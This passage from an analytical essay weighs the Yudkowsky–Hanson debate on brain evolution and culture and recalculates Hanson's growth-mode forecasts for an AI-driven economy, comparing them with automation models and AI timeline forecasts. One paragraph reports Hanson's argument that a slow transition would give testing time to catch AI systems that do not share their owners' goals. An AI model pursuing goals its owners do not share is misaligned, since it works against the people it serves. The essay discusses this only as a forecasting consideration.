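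Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each improvement took much longer than the last. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *H. erectus*. He supports this with a result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and the expected number of generations it takes is

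2 × ln(N) / s

In a population of 100,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3% has a 6% chance of spreading, and takes 768 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 23,000 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, the brain's evolution would have stalled.

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* suggests how modest changes could have added up to so much under steady selection. Perhaps understanding others better led human ancestors to understand themselves better, then to language, and then to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. Each change made the next more likely, and chimpanzees never made the first one. Yudkowsky offers this as a guess and says that the order is hard to tell from fossils.

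Time is an imperfect measure of how much selection an improvement required. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably intensified as hominins competed more through cleverness, in which case the later improvements took more selection than their dates suggest. He still thinks returns were roughly proportional to selection, though he allows that sexual selection could have rewarded small gains in intelligence out of proportion to their practical use.

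The fossils fit Yudkowsky's argument less well for recent periods, because brain size stopped increasing about 300,000 years ago. He infers from the size of Neanderthal brains that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains as such. Narrow birth canals may have limited head size, or the benefits of a larger brain may no longer have outweighed the drawbacks. His argument depends mostly on how the brain is organized, and fossils can't show whether that kept improving.

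The energy argument has a larger gap. In Chu's model, better tools make a larger brain more valuable, so brains grow without any improvement in their design. The fossil record of brain size looks the same whether better design or better tools made larger brains worthwhile.

### Culture or brain design

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argues that culture can explain human dominance without any large advantage in the design of individual brains. When some people took up farming or industry, others could also gain by copying them or trading with them. Chimpanzees couldn't copy or trade enough to benefit from human culture. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), an imaginary sceptic asks why chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genes with hominins, would not be 95% as good at trading ideas. A commenter answers that improvements in hominin brains couldn't cross the species boundary,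 so they spread only as hominins spread.

In his second argument, Hanson says that whatever first changed in humans made their capacity to support people grow faster but did not immediately increase it. He infers that any improvement in brain design must have helped mainly by spreading innovations. But this depends on the assumed starting population of 10,000. If the true number was much higher, the first humans may have gained in numbers straight away, and the inference fails.

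Yudkowsky accepts that culture deserves some of the credit, and that the more it deserves, the less is left for better brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he considers the objection that humans may have outdone chimpanzees mainly because there were many of them and they could share knowledge, and that a species may be able to gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once. If so, a still better brain would not bring another gain of the same kind. He replies that humans may have crossed only a small part of the threshold, since people still teach skills slowly through speech and can't copy them directly between brains. He also finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already passed every important threshold.

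Both accept that culture mattered and that thresholds exist, but they disagree about whether improving minds further could repeat the gain that started human growth. Yudkowsky later discussed the same question with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had once found it fairly compelling that AI would take off because humans had, but he changed his mind after looking more closely at the transition from chimpanzees to humans. He argued that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human takeoff and that AI training would have no equivalent. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have other advantages, such as the ability to run more and more of it.

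Young children outperform chimpanzees most clearly in social learning, which at first seems to support Hanson. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* argues that a difference between living species is weak evidence of what first separated them. Chihuahuas differ from wolves in being harmless, but unusual harmlessness is not what first set their ancestors apart. Children's talent for learning from others could likewise be a result of long dependence on culture.

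Farming and industry show that growth can accelerate greatly without better brains. This supports Hanson's claim that culture is powerful, which Yudkowsky accepts. Yudkowsky infers that minds able to improve their own design should grow faster still, but that can't be tested against human history because humans have never had that ability.

The best evidence for Hanson's view comes from the long period when people had brains of modern size but made little lasting progress. People could evidently invent the blades and bone points of early Africa, but they seem to have had difficulty keeping and spreading them. A late change in how the brain was organized could also have ended this period, and skulls would not show it. Even if culture explains why growth sped up, it does not explain why only hominins accumulated so much culture. Differences in brain design are among the most likely reasons.

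## What the early entries do to the forecast of an AI mode

The arithmetic of Hanson's forecast is the same whether culture or better brains started human growth. He assumes that each mode grows faster than the last by a similar factor and lasts for a similar number of doublings. The brain row adds one figure for each assumption. Including it barely changes how fast the next mode should grow, but moves the expected date later by decades.

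### Speed

Hanson treats every jump, including the next one, as a draw from the same distribution. He divides industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each past jump to get three candidates for the next doubling time.

| Past jump | Size in powers of two | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunters | 7.3 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunters to farmers | 7.9 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farmers to industry | 7.2 | 2.3 weeks |

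The figure from brains falls between the other two, so removing it leaves the range at 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Measuring brains differently would not change the forecast much either. The various choices of starting brain and endpoint gave jumps of about 110 to 240, which imply doubling times of 10 to 21 days. With the powers of brain mass considered earlier, the jump ranges from 76 to 455, but the next doubling time is still between 5 and 30 days.

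The choice of model matters more. In Hanson's sum of four exponentials, the candidates are 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The brain row gives the 0.1, but the human terms alone cover the whole range.

The forecast also depends on the industrial doubling time. With the observed 15 years instead of the model's 6.3, the jump from farming to industry shrinks to a factor of about 60, and the three candidate doubling times for an AI mode become roughly three weeks, five weeks and three months. With the current 21 years, they are about one month, seven weeks and six months.

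In his later articles, Hanson does not always distinguish between the two doubling times. In IEEE Spectrum he expects growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, while dividing 6.3 years by them gives roughly a week to a month. In the 2004 essay, Hanson forecast a doubling time of 7 to 16 days. The 7-day figure requires growth to speed up by a factor of about 300, and the only jump that large in the essay is the one from the expanding universe to brains. Without that jump, the range would start at about nine days.

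### Timing

By Hanson's count, industry had doubled world product more than nine times by 2000, compared with 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.6 for farming. If industry lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996 respectively, and both dates had passed when he wrote. This rule gives a future date only if it includes the row for animal brain growth, whose 16 doublings put the transition in 2072.

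Hanson also tried counting only the growth that comes after industry overtakes the older modes in 2020. The table compares the results.

| Way of counting | From the human modes | From brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, all growth due to industry | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred model, growth after 2020 only | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
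| The 2008 article | already overdue | about 2075 |

The brain date is always the latest, by at least 45 years wherever dates can be compared. The forecast in the 2004 essay also depends on the brain entry, though the essay doesn't say so. It predicts a new mode within about seven industrial doublings, or seventy years, and doesn't explain why it uses seven. Industry had doubled a little over nine times by then, so seven more doublings would bring the total to about sixteen, the number in the brain row.

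The count of 16 brain doublings depends on how brain size is measured and which animals are included. If size is measured by surface area instead of mass, brains doubled 11 times, and the preferred model puts the transition in the early 2020s. If it is measured by the square of mass, they doubled 32 times, and the date moves to around 2200. A row for land animals with hands, starting from a tenth of a gram and stopping two million years ago, has about 12 doublings, which gives a date in the 2030s. None of these choices changed the forecast doubling time of the next mode by more than a few weeks.

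The dates also depend on industrial growth accelerating as the model predicts, and it has not. At the current 21 years per doubling, industry would complete its sixteenth doubling around 2140 rather than 2072. Under the other way of counting, a 15-year doubling time moves the dates from 2067, 2075 and 2120 to about 2134, 2154 and 2260.

Even whether a transition is overdue depends on how De Long measured output. He included a factor of four for better products since 1800, which accounts for two of industry's nine doublings. Without it, industry would have completed only about seven doublings by 2000. It would have matched farming's total around 2008 and would match hunting's around 2034. These dates are rough because removing the factor would also change the fitted model.

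Transitions may not come after a fixed number of doublings. Hanson mentions a version of the enabling scale in which a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new mode, and chance decides exactly when one succeeds. A cruder assumption is that every doubling has the same chance of producing a transition. Across hunting, farming and industry there have been two transitions in about 27 doublings, or 7.4% per doubling. Adding brains makes it three transitions in 43 doublings, or 7.0%. At 21 years per doubling, the chance of a new mode within a century is about 30% without brains and 28% with them. Under this assumption, no transition is ever overdue, and including the brain row no longer has much effect on the forecast date.

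### What a third jump is worth

The brain row might still help by making the forecast of speed less uncertain. A prediction interval measures this. If n past jumps have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the interval that should contain the next jump 95% of the time is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

All jumps are expressed in powers of two. The multiplier t allows for the uncertainty in estimating the true spread from only a few jumps. It is 12.7 for two jumps, 4.3 for three and 3.2 for four. The formula assumes that there will be another jump and that all jumps are independent draws from one normal distribution.

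The two human jumps, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings of the growth rate, give an estimate of 7.55 ± 7.7 for the next one. The next mode could then be anything from slightly slower than industry to 39,000 times faster, with a doubling time between seven years and 85 minutes. Adding the jump of 7.3 from brains narrows the estimate to 7.5 ± 1.9. The next mode would then grow about 50 to 650 times faster than industry, with a doubling time between three and a half days and seven weeks.

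This single row narrows the interval a lot, mostly because t falls from 12.7 to 4.3, which it would do whatever the size of the third jump. Any third jump between about 30 and 1,150 would have narrowed the interval. The dates chosen for the brain era almost guaranteed a jump in that range, so little of the narrowing comes from the fossil data.

The jumps are not independent either, since two of them use the hunting doubling time. The next table shows the intervals recalculated under other assumptions about the data.

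| Assumption | Human jumps only | With brains |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's figures | ± 7.7 | ± 1.9 |
| Hunting population doubled twice as fast | ± 3.3 | ± 3.7 |
| Hunting began with 100,000 people, not 10,000 | ± 16 | ± 5.3 |
| Industry doubles every 15 years | ± 22 | ± 5.0 |

In the second row, adding brains makes the forecast slightly less certain. In the last two rows, it still reduces the uncertainty a great deal, but the interval is plus or minus five powers of two, so the next doubling time could be 32 times longer or shorter than the central estimate. The narrow figure of 1.9 requires both the assumed 10,000 founders and an industrial growth rate that nobody has observed.

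Splitting off the human lineage undoes the improvement. If hominin brains, with their doubling time of 1.7 million years, form a separate mode, the jump from animals to hunters becomes two jumps by factors of about 20 and 7, or 4.3 and 2.9 powers of two. Together with the human jumps, these give 5.6 ± 8.4 powers of two, a wider interval than the human jumps give alone. A jump by a factor of 7 to 20 would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between nine months and two years, and a 6.3-year doubling time to between four and eleven months.

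Treating that growth as a transition instead keeps the narrower interval. But the forecast is not precise, because its uncertainty changes from a factor of four to a factor of more than 300 depending on how one classifies fewer than two doublings of skull volume.

Adding the brain row widens the interval for the timing of an AI mode, even on Hanson's own figures. The human modes lasted 8.9 and 7.6 doublings, which gives an interval of 8.3 ± 14 doublings. With brains included, it is 10.8 ± 22. The upper end rises from about 23 doublings to 33, and the lower end is below zero in both cases.

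### The sequence in recent arguments about AI

Hanson still uses the sequence, but with looser numbers. After ChatGPT alarmed many people, he wrote on Overcoming Bias that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries, and may then double every few months or faster. In 2000 he expected this transition within a century, followed by doubling times of weeks. The newer doubling time is closer to what the observed industrial growth rate implies.

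Hanson also expects the transition to last roughly a decade, and argues that this would give ordinary software testing plenty of time to reveal AI systems that do not share their owners' goals. This estimate depends on which earlier transition is used. Scaled to a doubling time of 15 years, the transition to industry would last about seven years, the transition to farming two months, and the growth of hominin brains, if that was a transition, about eleven months. Only the transition to industry supports his estimate, although he now believes that farming also began more gradually than his 2000 model suggested.

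Even a gradual transition would leave little time between the first clear sign and very fast growth. In an example from Hanson's 2004 essay, the world economy grows by 6% in 2040. Growth rises noticeably to 8% in 2042, then to 14%, 50% and 150% in the next three years, and to 500% in 2046.

Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's concern about AI, replied to the restatement in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Shapira accepts that the growth table shows a trend but sees no rule for when such a trend applies. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would work out its physical effects, and nobody would object that an economic collapse within minutes breaks the historical pattern of slow transitions. Shapira suspects that people reason about causes to decide whether a trend is relevant, and that the trend then adds little. Comparing a plan with similar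 past projects helps because planners are known to be too optimistic, but that does not make extrapolation reliable in general.

In the comments, Hanson replies that Shapira appeals only to uncertainty and offers no other basis for estimating rates of change. This is fair as far as rates are concerned, since we can't estimate from a causal story without numbers whether growth will speed up by a factor of 3 or 300. Shapira answers, still without giving a rate, that capable AI designs are probably simple, so the path to one need not be long, and that computer science can constrain such a future when history cannot.

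The brain row illustrates Shapira's point about causes coming first, since Hanson included it because of a causal claim about what had to come before an economy. He also chose AI as the likely next mode by reasoning about costs. Wages make up about 70% of world income, so cheap substitutes for labour could change growth more than cheap energy or land. The sequence suggests how large a change to expect, but he could not tell from it where to look for one.

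On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed a different extrapolation that they associate with Hanson. AI has automated only a very small share of the economy so far, and extending that trend suggests that full automation is centuries away. They reject this method and prefer to count the core abilities AI still lacks and ask how quickly it gained earlier ones. A centuries-long timeline for full automation is hard to reconcile with the 2072 transition in Hanson's other extrapolation, but it is compatible with a transition in "the next few centuries".

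Other economists use a shorter history. Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, presents the move to autonomous, AI-driven innovation as the third transition in a series. Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum, counts the next transition as at least the third and perhaps the fifth, depending on whether the universe and brains belong on the list.

Even the Industrial Revolution, the best-documented jump, may be a poor precedent for an AI mode. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, reports that British income per head grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by 1.02% from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times faster. But years with ten times the average growth were fairly common early in the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer today, so Clancy measures the acceleration against the usual variation from year to year. By that measure,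 an acceleration of the same size now would raise growth in the most advanced economies to about 2.8% a year.

Clancy's method gives a far smaller jump than Hanson's, but it may do so for the wrong reason. Bad harvests could have made medieval growth erratic even if the economy could not have grown faster for long. Nobody can apply the method to the early entries, because Hanson's hunting data have gaps of more than 700,000 years and there are no annual figures for the size of the largest animal brain.

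### Forecasts from the economics of automation

Most current forecasts of growth under AI start from what machines can do and what remains for people. The economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that automating intelligence could well raise growth above the roughly 2% a year that the United States has maintained for 150 years, but that "weak links" will slow the acceleration. A weak link is a task that limits total output however well everything else goes. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive (Conversable Economist, 2026).

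Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so perfect automation of software would raise output by less than 1%. Perfect automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise it by about 18%. This result is sensitive to σ, and at 0.75 the same automation would more than triple output.

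In the full model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. If machines improve relative to people as fast as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that nothing in the model limits growth any longer.

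Hanson's growth formula belongs to the same mathematical family as Jones and Tonetti's, but their values for the power differ. Jones and Tonetti's value of σ corresponds to a power of −2.3 in Hanson's formula, where his fits gave 2.4 and 0.094. With a negative power, the slower-growing part of the economy comes to determine overall growth, and a new mode cannot take over however fast it grows. The comparison is loose, because Hanson combines whole ways of producing and Jones and Tonetti combine single tasks. But Hanson's forecast does assume that the next transition will have a positive power, as the last two did. His tables have only a question mark for the power of the transition from brains to hunters, so the brain row cannot help test that assumption.

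Hanson accepts much of the case for weak links. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that most tasks complement one another, and that improving one small sector would not start a new mode. Finney, when he circulated the 2004 essay, noted that Hanson had also concluded that economies are slow to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer. But Hanson argues that human tasks may form a plateau. He pictures machine ability as a rising sea that covers one task after another until it reaches a wide plain of tasks that people do about equally well. A small further rise then covers them all. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks instead keep getting harder to automate, and people can go on doing the last ones for decades.

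*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt the slope. The model treats all ideas alike, so AI that improves AI has no special role. Firms would also have strong reasons to direct research at whichever tasks were holding them back. Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

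Recent growth forecasts vary widely. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three cases up to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and output grows by 15% a year. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), compares that rate to the growth that transformed China over a quarter of a century. She objects that such studies rarely ask what people would want the extra output for. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect capabilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. At the high end, a guest on Forethought's podcast used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that an economy could double about once a year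 if labour were free.

The table converts these forecasts into doubling times.

| Source | Growth or condition | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, preferred model | Next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Overcoming Bias | After a transition in the next few centuries | A few months or less |
| Forethought | Labour is free | About 1 year |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Under 3 years |
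| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | 15% by 2030 | 5 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Nearly 10% by 2040 | About 7 years |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% over 10 to 15 years | 14 to 18 years |
| Clancy | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, all business | 2.5% by 2075 | 28 years |

Some of these figures describe the United States or other advanced economies, not the world. Even so, the fast case for 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's model only brings growth close to the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson assigns to ordinary industry. Only the sequence of growth modes leads to doubling times of weeks, and it does so whether or not it includes animal brain growth. The size of Cambrian brains and the number of early hominins cannot narrow the gap between the rows, because that gap depends on how many tasks remain hard to automate and for how long.

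### Forecasts from recent AI progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach certain abilities, not how fast the economy will grow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

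Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then extended several recent trends. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. These trends overlap and partly depend on the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But they measure the process that the forecast is about, and new data can prove them wrong within months.

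Hanson's dates have neither advantage. A forecaster who put the next mode in 2072 because brains doubled 16 times would have no reason to move that date when AI research sped up, because the calculation doesn't involve AI. The two kinds of forecast can also both be right, since AI could surpass experts in 2027 while weak links delay its effect on world product for decades.

The long record could still serve as a starting point to revise with newer evidence. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may remain far apart because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. The equal chance per doubling gives one such starting belief. If we count only the human modes, at 21 years per doubling, the chance that a new growth mode begins in a given year is about 0.35%, or one in 283. Evidence about AI would have to favour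 a transition in 2027 by nearly 300 to 1 to raise that to an even chance. Including half a billion years of brain growth lowers the starting chance to one in 301.
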